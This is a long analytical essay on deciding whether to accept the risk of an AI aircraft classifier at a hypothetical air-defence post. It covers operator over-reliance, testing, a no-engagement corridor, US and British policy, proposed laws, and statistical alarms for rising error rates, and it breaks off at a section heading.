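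The West Point cadets judged before seeing the advice, but by a rough calculation they still changed about 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice. If the airfield's operators misjudged 10 per cent of friendly aircraft and then changed 11 per cent of their right answers, they would confirm about 20 per cent of wrong labels, or 1.2 a month compared with 3.3. The experiment did not test how much of this improvement comes from judging first, because no group saw the advice before answering. Judging first does not help with flights that are hard for both the operator and the classifier.

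Planted test cases are false labels that staff insert among real ones to keep operators looking for mistakes. If the classifier labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, operators will see such an error less than once a month. Planting four more a month would give them regular practice in rejecting false labels. The NTSB's evidence on rare failures suggests this would help, though it does not measure how much.

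Planting fake attacks to test operators creates a new hazard, because an operator may dismiss a real attack as another test. The launcher has to be physically unable to fire at a planted track, and staff need to reveal each test as soon as the operator has answered. If the planted cases look different from real ones, operators will learn to spot the tests and stay just as inattentive to everything else.

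At high dependence, training operators to recognise aircraft would barely lower the limit. Reducing dependence from high to low would lower it from 3.3 to 0.9, even if operators became no better at recognising aircraft. Instructors should therefore concentrate on teaching operators when to doubt the label, which is the purpose of training on known errors.

At the airfield, instructors would have no errors to teach from, because the classifier correctly labelled all 300 friendly aircraft in the test. They would need examples from the developer or other airfields. A software update may also correct the errors operators have learned to recognise and introduce others, so the training material needs revising with each update.

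Finally, the post needs a practised way to work without the classifier. If an update goes wrong and the post has no alternative, its commander must choose between a faulty classifier and an undefended airfield. But simply switching the classifier off could be far more dangerous. An operator who misjudged 10 per cent of 600 friendly aircraft in a month would mistake 60 of them for hostile ones. Manual working therefore needs stricter rules for firing, such as confirmation from headquarters, and will let more hostile aircraft through. Regular drills take time, but they would let the post measure how much slower manual working is and check whether its operators still have the skills for it.

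### Design limits or real-time override

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. It may be carrying explosives or a family, and the soldiers judge which by looking at how it moves and whether its behaviour fits the neighbourhood. The usual view is that only people can make this judgement.

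Santoro replies that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, developers can in principle put them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on an intuition affected by stress and fatigue. Any method will sometimes result in a missed threat or an attack on an innocent driver, and commanders should decide beforehand how to balance those errors. Operators would still watch the system for signs of a general breakdown, but they wouldn't second-guess each decision.

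The argument is persuasive about the balance between errors, because an operator with 30 seconds should not have to decide how many missed attacks are worth one friendly aircraft. It is weaker as a case against individual checks, because Santoro objects to relying on an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had little more information than its system. When one aircraft is approaching, the airfield's operator has the flight schedule and the radio, which provide information that the classifier lacks.

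Santoro also asks why a person should do better than a model in a situation new to both. The operator often would not identify the aircraft any better, but can notice that something is odd and hold fire without identifying it. Holding fire is risky if the aircraft is hostile, and commanders can decide in advance when to accept that risk.

Watching for general breakdowns suits systems that make many decisions with small consequences. At the airfield, which gets about 26 hostile labels a month, several crews could be dead before a pattern of wrong engagements became visible. Monitoring also requires sustained attention, which the Uber operator did not give. Santoro presents no data on whether operators are better at detecting breakdowns than at catching individual errors. Design limits can be no better than the knowledge behind them, and two weeks of testing at the airfield is not enough to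 rule out an error rate of 18 per cent for helicopters.

### Testing the five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress protect the person's role by requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

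According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. One of its sources is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a study in which 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own.

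Participants' counts of the cars showed no clear improvement after about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars showed none after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. ARI's seven seconds therefore matches only counting, the simplest part of the task. An air-defence operator needs to know how many aircraft there are, where they are going and how fast.

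Other research gives some support to 5 seconds. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice, but drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. In another study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were already driving. A later review, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, also gives about 8 seconds for noticing hazards, and about 12 for feeling safe enough to take over. The 12-second figure appears to come from a pilot test with seven people.

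These participants only had to look at the traffic. At the airfield, the quickest check takes 15 seconds, and checking the flight schedule takes another 30. Five seconds is enough to read the label and press a button, but not to check anything. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single lead time suits every takeover, because the time needed depends on how complicated the traffic is. They also found that participants who felt short of time did not necessarily perform worse, so asking operators whether they had enough time cannot replace testing them.

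ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum and acknowledges that operators also need training, a suitable display and commanders who expect them to question the system. But it says that with ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so manual and automatic modes hardly differ. By that reasoning, a five-second minimum would still allow operators to rubber-stamp recommendations, which it is meant to prevent.

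The Patriot case does not support the proposed minimum either. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado incident, but according to the British account, the crew had about a minute. If the British figure is right, they had twelve times the minimum and still fired, because they lacked an independent source of information. The exclusion for urgent defence might also exempt systems such as Patriot, the source of ARI's main examples.

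At the airfield, an operator with 120 seconds would have less than five seconds per aircraft only if more than 24 arrived together. Even then, it is unclear whether the law would apply, because the operator already approves each engagement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways see a similar gap in the Pentagon's directive.

A minimum based on how long the checks take would be more useful. Looking at the radar picture and the flight schedule takes 45 seconds, so one operator could handle two aircraft in 120 seconds. If four arrived, the post would need a second operator or would have to leave two unengaged. That may be unacceptable in a real attack, but the commander would at least know what the rule provided in return. ARI's proposal does have one advantage whatever the number, because it would make removing the person a deliberate exception that someone has to justify.

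### Certification before purchase

ARI's second proposal would require developers to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards them a contract. A document called a model card would record the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which the developer validated the system, and the failures found in testing. It would also list uses for which the system is not certified.

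Certification gives planners information they need for other controls, though it does not stop a wrong engagement by itself. A card stating that the training data contained few helicopters would justify a limit on helicopters from the first day. The card would also give instructors the known errors that the airfield's own test did not provide. Requiring the card as part of the purchase would settle the government's access to this information.

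The proposal sets no maximum error rate, so two certified classifiers could differ greatly in how often they are wrong. A certificate issued before purchase also cannot cover an airfield's unusual approach route or later updates. The certificate should be required before the local assessment starts, but it should not replace that assessment.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has taken a different approach in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft requires means of intervening in or terminating a system's operation, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. These are mostly engineering requirements, which rank high in the Army's order of preference, but stopping a system still depends on someone knowing when to do it.

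The draft gives the Pentagon's operational test office the additional job of checking that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill.

### What commanders can do themselves

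Commanders do not have to wait for a new law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, recommended five measures in an April 2025 brief on decision-support systems:

- Set the time, place and context in which forces may use the system, and prepare them to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.
- Train operators in its capabilities and limits, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations.
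- Certify units regularly, and share performance data with analysts and testers.
- Appoint a Responsible AI officer in the unit, similar to a safety officer.
- Have that officer document the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

CSET wrote mainly about commanders who combine large amounts of information to plan operations, but the measures also suit a small post. The exercise that measures the operators' catch rate could also serve as their exam, with 29 catches in a row needed to pass.

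Limiting where and when a post uses the classifier is the only measure that directly reduces how many aircraft a wrong label can endanger, so a post with little time should start there. Training changes how operators respond to labels, while certification and record-keeping help the unit find out whether its controls still work.

### A no-engagement corridor at the airfield

The airfield's planners mark out a corridor of airspace for friendly aircraft and program the launcher not to fire at anything inside it, whatever the classifier and operator decide. This is an engineering control because it works even if the operator is tired or believes the classifier's label. It still depends on the radar locating each aircraft correctly.

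If 95 per cent of the 600 friendly flights a month use the corridor, 30 remain exposed to a wrong engagement. With the classifier's 1 per cent limit and high dependence, the new limit is 30 × 0.01 × 0.55, or about 0.17 wrong engagements a month.

| Dependence | Limit without the corridor | Limit with the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.6 a month | 0.03 a month |
| High | 3.3 a month | 0.17 a month |
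| Complete | 6 a month | 0.3 a month |

The corridor reduces the number of exposures but not the risk in each one. An aircraft outside it still has up to a 1 in 180 chance of being shot at, which is above the Army's "frequent" anchor of 1 in 500. If the planners count every friendly flight as an exposure, including those in the corridor, the rate is about 1 in 3,600. What the planners count can therefore change the risk level from extremely high to high, so they should report the monthly number alongside it.

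The figure of 0.17 also assumes that aircraft outside the corridor are no harder to classify than the rest. They probably are harder, since many will be damaged, lost or off course. If 5 per cent of the 300 test flights were outside the corridor, that is only 15 flights, and the upper limit on their error rate is 18 per cent. The estimate then becomes 30 × 0.18 × 0.55, or about 3 wrong engagements a month, hardly better than before. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 flights outside the corridor without an error. One airfield has 30 such flights a month, so this would take ten months, though special test flights could shorten that.

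The corridor's drawback is that the post does not fire at hostile drones inside it. If 2 of the month's 20 hostile aircraft flew through it, the post would let both through. An enemy who noticed that the post never fired there could send all 20 that way. The planners could make the corridor harder to exploit by opening it only when friendly flights are due and moving it from day to day. But a pilot who had not received the change might then fly yesterday's route, outside the new corridor, where the post can fire.

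## Deciding whether to accept the risk, and who decides

With the corridor in place, the classifier could still lead the post to fire at up to 0.17 friendly aircraft a month, or about two a year. Step three ends when someone with the authority to decide accepts or refuses that risk.

### Tolerance, authority and benefit

In the U.S. Army manual, the commander is the "risk acceptance authority". Staff officers analyse hazards and recommend controls but do not accept the risk. When a risk exceeds the tolerance set by higher command, subordinates have to refer the decision upward and report the specific hazards.

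Suppose a regional commander lets post commanders accept risks up to "high". With the corridor, the risk is "extremely high" if planners count only the flights outside it, but "high" if they count every friendly flight, so the post commander may accept it only under the second count. Whoever sets the tolerance should specify how to measure the risk, preferably as events a month for the whole post.

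A risk within the tolerance may still not be worth taking. The manual quotes joint doctrine, in which leaders "balance risk cost with mission benefits", and one of the manual's four principles is to accept no unnecessary risk. If the post could stop as many hostile aircraft more safely, the classifier's risk would be unnecessary. The commander therefore needs figures for working both with and without the classifier.

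A sergeant looking at an icy road can reasonably make the risk decision in real time, but nobody can tell how often a classifier is wrong just by looking at it. The decision to start using one should therefore always be deliberate and written.

### Evidence the commander cannot judge

Passing a decision up the chain of command usually brings it to someone better equipped to make it. A battalion commander has probably seen more river crossings than a platoon leader, and can send engineers. When the decision involves a learned system, the senior officer still has more authority but may not understand the evidence any better than the junior one.

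To judge the classifier, a commander would need to know how closely the test flights resemble next month's traffic, how many versions the developer tried before submitting this one, and which failures the developer already knows about. The developer has most of this information, but it also wants to sell the product.

The commander cannot count on the Pentagon's project offices to fill the gap. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system in service. The survey covered only ten of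 more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it can't reliably show how common these problems are. But before accepting a risk on the assumption that someone is monitoring the system for failures, a commander should find out who is responsible for doing so.

Expert help is also scarce. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. A headquarters could instead keep one adviser, independent of the developer, to serve all ten airfields. If the developer will not answer a question, the adviser should record the answer as unknown, and the commander should be free to refuse the system for that reason alone.

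### One fault at ten airfields

If ten post commanders each accept up to 0.17 wrong engagements a month, the ten airfields together could have 1.7 a month, and a shared fault could cause several in one night. Each commander may have acted within their authority, but nobody has accepted the combined risk.

The damage can also extend beyond the aircrew. Gallego warns in his letter to the defence secretary that a friendly-fire incident could lead a host country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace, and that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident for that purpose. A post commander has no authority to accept the loss of access to a country's bases.

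Headquarters and the post commanders should each accept part of the risk. The headquarters that chooses the software version for all ten airfields should accept the risks that come with the software, such as gaps in the training data. Each post commander should accept local risks, such as an unusual approach route or a shortage of operators. A post commander should be able to refuse the classifier even if headquarters has accepted it, and headquarters should be able to withdraw it everywhere.

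A programme manager may also have signed an earlier document accepting the risk of incomplete software checks under the *System Safety* standard. If so, the commanders who inherit that risk need to see the document.

### What the record should contain

The Army's worksheet, DD Form 2977, is the natural place to record the decision. For a learned system, the form needs more detail about the evidence and when acceptance of the risk ends. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example.

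| Entry | At the airfield |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | Shooting down a friendly aircraft outside the corridor after a wrong hostile label |
| Best guess | 0.017 a month, from the developer's estimate of one wrong label in 1,000 |
| Upper limit | 0.17 a month, from the post's own test |
| Evidence | 300 friendly tracks without an error, over two weeks of peacetime, on one software version |
| Weakest assumption | Flights outside the corridor are no harder to classify. The test included only 15 of them, and on those alone the limit is about 3 a month |
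| Controls it depends on | Corridor loaded in the launcher; no operator handling more than two aircraft at once |
| Alternative considered | Working without the classifier |
| Acceptance lapses | After 30 days, or at once after a software update, a wrong hostile label, a helicopter exercise or jamming of the identification signal |
| If it lapses | The post works without the classifier until someone signs again |
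| Accepted by | Name, rank and date, with the name of the technical adviser |

The record must include both the best guess and the limit. A classifier with 300 clean tracks and one with 3,000 could have the same best guess, and a commander who saw only the best guess would not know that one classifier had ten times as much evidence.

Acceptance also needs an expiry date. Without one, it continues until somebody has a reason to reopen it, most likely an accident. The other conditions that end it must be events that people at the post can notice. A scheduled helicopter exercise is easy to recognise, but "a significant change in traffic" would leave a tired operator to decide what is significant.

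The record should name the person who accepted the risk, because officers change jobs every few years. If it names only "headquarters", a new commander can inherit the risk without considering it. For the same reason, the acceptance should lapse when the person who signed it leaves.

If the post shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators can use the record to decide fairly who was responsible. The commander answers for whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, and the developer for any known failure it concealed. Headquarters answers for an update it approved without telling the posts. The operator answers for skipping a check there was time to make, but should not be blamed for having only 30 seconds per aircraft if someone senior accepted that arrangement. One loss would not prove that accepting the risk was wrong, since the commander had agreed to a limit of about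 two a year. A commander should sign only if they could defend that limit to the crew's families.

### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The 2023 revision is now in force. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets requirements that weapons must meet, and officials work through a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions, according to Breaking Defense.

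The most demanding requirement for autonomous weapons is a senior review, held once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

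This is risk acceptance at a very high level, which is appropriate for a fault that many units would share. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they select and engage materiel, such as incoming drones or missiles, and not people. The airfield post would be exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator approves each target. If its commander let it fire unless the operator objected, it might still be exempt as an operator-supervised weapon defending a base.

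Armed forces have used automatic defences of this kind for decades, which helps to explain the exemption. However, the exemption depends on the weapon's mission and the operator's role, regardless of whether the weapon identifies aircraft with written rules or a trained classifier. A post commander therefore cannot assume that anyone in Washington has examined the classifier. Outsiders cannot easily check what the reviews have covered either because, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

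### The 2026 memorandum and the targeting doctrine

The June 2026 memorandum that ordered an update to the directive describes the changes only in general terms. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump asks for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. There was no sign of the update by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

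The memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, so it does not settle who is accountable for a friendly aircraft. A clause more useful for risk acceptance requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should rule out a secret update at the airfield, though an office in Washington could still approve an update without the post commander's knowledge.

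The memorandum also requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside the intended operating conditions. It gives no figure for that level, and a two-week test in ordinary traffic could not establish it. Intelligence and defence officials had until early October to submit standard testing methods, for publication "where appropriate".

The Joint Staff went further in its revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April without an announcement. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt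 completely autonomous systems".

This passage comes from a chapter on the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Under the same doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. As software takes over more of the individual decisions, a commander's responsibility rests increasingly on the decision to switch the system on. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. A commander who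 switches a system on would have to show the grounds for that confidence in an acceptance record.

### Named duty holders in Britain

Britain has a stricter tradition of holding individuals responsible for accepting risk, at least for flying. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. After Charles Haddon-Cave's review, the Ministry of Defence made named "duty holders" personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft in their charge. They must keep that risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", and refer it to a more senior duty holder if they cannot.

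That second test can rule out a risk that a tolerance alone would allow. If another month of testing would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the classifier, a duty holder would have to explain why the extra month was not worthwhile. The US Army's rule against unnecessary risk has a similar purpose, but puts less explicit pressure on the person signing. The British system covers the safety of flying and was not designed for decisions to shoot, so applying it to the airfield post would extend its scope.

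British policy on the weapons themselves is about as flexible as American policy. The ministry's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or limits set beforehand can satisfy this. At a British airfield, it would therefore be clearer who had accepted the risk than whether an operator must approve each launch.

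### The risk of waiting

Refusing a system is also a risk decision. If the airfield leaves its classifier off, drones that it would have caught may get through and kill people on the airfield. Ordinary safety reviews can miss this risk because officials may face an inquiry for approving a faulty weapon but usually not for delaying a good one.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to correct that imbalance for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a directive he signed on 28 September, under which commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and every approval hurdle needs an owner and a deadline. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November tells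 officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

Much of this would improve the airfield's decision. Temporary approvals suit a system whose evidence grows every month, and a signed refusal requires the official to state what evidence is missing. The official should also sign an explanation when approving the system.

The rules for reusing earlier approvals need more care. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. For a learned system, retraining or a different mix of friendly traffic should count as such a change. Officials must also use existing clearances to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. But how often the classifier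 wrongly labels aircraft as hostile depends mainly on which friendly aircraft fly past, and two airfields can face identical drones while one has far more helicopters.

The memo allows temporary approvals where tests support a "low or manageable" risk. In the Army's matrix, a hazard that could kill an aircrew is never low risk, so temporary approval at the airfield would depend on what "manageable" means.

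Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande make a broader case for speed. They write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. They also argue that sending machines forward directly saves lives. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

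They recommend only that the military build experience before the next conflict, in training and exercises where it controls the environment. For a classifier, the military can do much of this learning with the display switched off, which doesn't endanger friendly aircraft. But a classifier doesn't help stop drones while its display is off, and testing it this way can't show how operators behave once they see the labels.

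### The case for a legal minimum

A commander under attack has a strong reason to accept more risk, but the people who bear that risk, such as an allied pilot returning late, have no say. This is the best argument for a minimum level of human involvement that no commander can waive. One reason to put that minimum in law is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would turn the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These records would help investigators establish what the commander had accepted and what the operator saw. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill it examined requires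 human judgement but does not detail what that would look like.

The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's the same month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiations were still under way in early December (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

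An international minimum standard is further away. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It cites a call by 163 states to negotiate. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Britain was among the countries that preferred a non-binding one, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, which cites the Guardian.

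If many drones attack at once, requiring a person to approve each launch may let some through. It may also do little to protect friendly aircraft, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a person in charge and about a minute to decide.

A law that required only a person's presence, or a few seconds' delay as in ARI's proposal, would therefore be weak. A stronger law would require that the operator be able to consult at least one source of information independent of the system before approving a launch. The airfield meets this standard for one or two aircraft but not for four. Its commander would have to add operators or accept that some aircraft go unengaged, a real drawback that Congress could debate openly.

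### With or without the classifier

The airfield's commander now has two options, both with the corridor in place. Without the classifier, the post fires only after headquarters confirms the target. Planners expect this option to cause 0.015 wrong engagements a month and miss 2 of the 20 hostile drones. With the classifier, they expect to miss 0.4 drones, but wrong engagements could be as high as 0.17 a month. Both counts of missed drones exclude any inside the corridor, which the post would let through either way.

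The classifier would therefore stop 1.6 more drones a month but could cause up to about 0.15 more wrong engagements. Dividing 1.6 by 0.15 gives roughly 10, so even at this upper limit, the classifier is the better choice if the commander considers a wrong engagement less than about 10 times as bad as a missed drone. This conclusion depends heavily on the evidence.

| Evidence about friendly flights outside the corridor | Limit on wrong engagements with the classifier | How many times worse than a missed drone a wrong engagement must be to favour leaving it off |
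|---|---|---|
| 300 clean tracks, if they apply to these flights | 0.17 a month | About 10 |
| 3,000 clean tracks, if they apply to these flights | 0.017 a month | About 1,000 |
| Only the 15 test flights that were outside the corridor | 3 a month | About 0.5 |

With 3,000 clean tracks, the two options are almost equally safe for friendly aircraft and the classifier is clearly better. In the last row, leaving the classifier off is better even if a missed drone is as bad as a wrong engagement. The commander's values matter less here than whether the flights outside the corridor resemble those in the test.

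One way to choose the weight is to count deaths. If a wrong engagement kills a crew of two, the 0.15 extra engagements in the first row would kill an average of 0.3 people a month. The classifier would save more than that if at least one person died for every five or so drones that got through. This count leaves out damaged aircraft, lost missions and the effect on allies. Many people would also consider killing one's own crew worse than failing to stop an enemy.

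The comparison is also unfair to the classifier, because its figure of 0.17 is an upper limit while 0.015 is a best guess. If operators alone mistook 10 per cent of the 30 exposed flights for hostile aircraft, headquarters would have to stop all but one in 200 of those mistakes to achieve 0.015. Proving the 0.015 figure by counting would take 6,000 flights without an error, or nearly 17 years at one airfield. If the developer's best guess for the classifier replaces the upper limit, the two options differ very little in wrong engagements.

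The classifier's benefit is also uncertain. Missing 0.4 of 20 drones a month is a rate of 2 per cent. But even after a month without a miss, the upper confidence limit would be almost 3 misses a month, which is worse than the 2 expected without the classifier. Lowering the limit to 2 per cent would take 150 hostile tracks without a miss. The benefit also depends on how many drones the enemy sends. If only 2 came in a month, the classifier would stop 0.16 more of them, and leaving it off would be better unless a missed drone was about as bad as a wrong engagement. Acceptance of the risk should therefore lapse when attacks become rare.

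Headquarters can settle the most important question in a month by running the classifier at all ten airfields with the display off. The airfields would collect about 300 friendly flights outside their corridors and 200 hostile tracks. Waiting would let through an expected 16 more drones in total, which may be too many during a heavy attack. If the classifier makes no errors, headquarters can apply the 0.17 limit to the average airfield with much more confidence and accept the risk for 30 days at a time. Collecting 3,000 friendly flights outside their corridors would take ten months on one software version. If the developer updates the classifier every three months, the airfields will never collect more than 900 on any version, and the limit will stay above 0.05.

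## Supervising the system in use and learning from incidents

Once the commander has signed, the post puts the controls in place (step four) and evaluates the results (step five). The U.S. Army's evaluation questions include whether the controls had the predicted effects and whether the residual risk on the worksheet was correct. A sergeant can answer much of this for a truck convoy by watching it, but someone has to collect the evidence deliberately for a classifier, because a wrong label looks the same as a right one.

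### Putting the controls in place

Several of the airfield's controls are software settings, which nobody can see by walking round the post. Before each shift, a named person should check that the launcher has the current corridor loaded and that the classifier is the version the commander signed for.

Reading a settings page is a weak check. With the launchers disconnected, staff can play a recorded track inside the corridor, approve an engagement and see whether the launcher refuses. They should repeat the test with a track just outside the boundary, because a corridor set too wide would leave the airfield undefended without any sign of a fault.

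### What supervisors look for

In step five, leaders watch for complacency and departures from standard, and have soldiers monitor fatigue, the state of the equipment and the weather. The manual warns that it takes "an extraordinary degree of discipline" to avoid complacency in repetitive work. This warning applies well to the operator, who may confirm correct labels for weeks. But a supervisor watching the operator cannot easily tell a careful confirmation from a careless one, and has nothing comparable to watch for in the classifier.

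A log can supply evidence about both. For every track, including those labelled friendly, the post should record:

- the inputs the classifier received, including any missing identification reply
- the label, the score behind it and the software version
- the operator's response, how long it took and which checks the operator opened
- the aircraft's true identity, once someone has established it, and how they did so.

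The file is small, at 620 tracks a month. The response times are the closest thing to a measure of complacency. If checking the radar picture and the flight schedule takes 45 seconds and operators have begun confirming labels in 10 seconds, they are skipping one or both checks, and a supervisor can act before anyone is hurt.

The log has to take the true identity from a source other than the operator's answer. At high dependence, operators confirm 55 per cent of wrong labels, so a log that counted every confirmed label as correct would record fewer than half of the classifier's mistakes.

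### The Pentagon's rule on recording versions

The Pentagon instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, contains a rule of this kind. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that software teams must keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into a package of evidence about the software, much like the list of components that suppliers already provide.

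The rule covers AI that helps to write or test software. If programmers used a coding assistant to write the airfield's display, they would have to record its name and version. But the rule does not plainly require a post to record which version of the classifier labelled a particular aircraft, and it does not cover the inputs, the label or the operator's response.

According to MeriTalk, automated tests written by AI must go through much the same review as tests written by hand, which matters if a unit relies on such a test to approve an update. Harper also reports that defence organisations must continuously monitor performance benchmarks while an "AI-enabled capability" is in operation. This requirement could apply to the classifier, but someone would still have to choose the benchmark and decide what result should stop the system.

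### Counting wrong labels

The airfield's first acceptance lapses as soon as the classifier wrongly labels a track hostile. This suits a classifier with a clean record, but if it mislabels 1 per cent of friendly tracks, the post would have to stop about every five days. If the commander then signs a new acceptance that allows for that rate, the post needs a rule for telling a month with more errors by chance from a classifier that is getting worse.

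At 1 per cent, 600 friendly tracks produce an average of 6 wrong labels a month, but the number varies by chance. If errors are independent and the average is m, the chance of exactly k errors in a month is close to

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Adding up the chances for 0 to 11 errors when m is 6 gives 98 per cent. An alarm set at 12 or more would therefore sound falsely in about 2 per cent of months, or once in roughly four years at one airfield.

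If the error rate doubles, m becomes 12 and the same alarm sounds in 54 per cent of months. The chance of two silent months in a row is 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 per cent, so the alarm detects the change within two months 79 per cent of the time. A lower alarm threshold would detect more changes but also cause more false alarms.

| Alarm level | False alarms, at 6 expected a month | Doubled rate caught in the first month | Doubled rate caught within two months |
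|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 15% of months | 84% | 98% |
| 12 or more | 2% of months | 54% | 79% |

The post can use both. At 9, it could take a minor precaution, such as having headquarters confirm each engagement. It could tolerate doing this unnecessarily about twice a year. At 12, it would switch off the classifier's display.

Even so, if the rate doubles, there is nearly an even chance that the count will stay below 12 in the first month. Meanwhile, with the corridor in place and high dependence, the limit on wrong engagements would rise from 0.17 to 0.33 a month. Staff should therefore examine every wrong label within a day of discovering it, without waiting for the monthly count. Four errors in a week that all involve the same type of helicopter are a reason to stop acting on labels for that type, whatever the monthly total.

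The alarm level also depends on the starting error rate, and 1 per cent was only the upper limit from the test. If the developer's estimate of one error in 1,000 is right, the post should expect 0.6 wrong labels a month. The rate could then rise tenfold, and an alarm set at 12 would still not sound in 98 per cent of months. An alarm set at 3 would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting that rise in the first month, with about as few false alarms as the alarm at 12 was meant to give. The post should therefore lower the alarm level as evidence of a lower error rate accumulates.

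Headquarters can detect a shared fault much faster than a single airfield can. Ten airfields at the 1 per cent rate would produce 60 wrong labels a month, and an alarm set at a combined count of 77 would sound falsely in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate doubled everywhere, that alarm would almost certainly sound in the first month. But if it doubled at only one airfield, the alarm would sound in only about 10 per cent of months, so each airfield still needs its own alarm.

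### When nobody learns what the aircraft was

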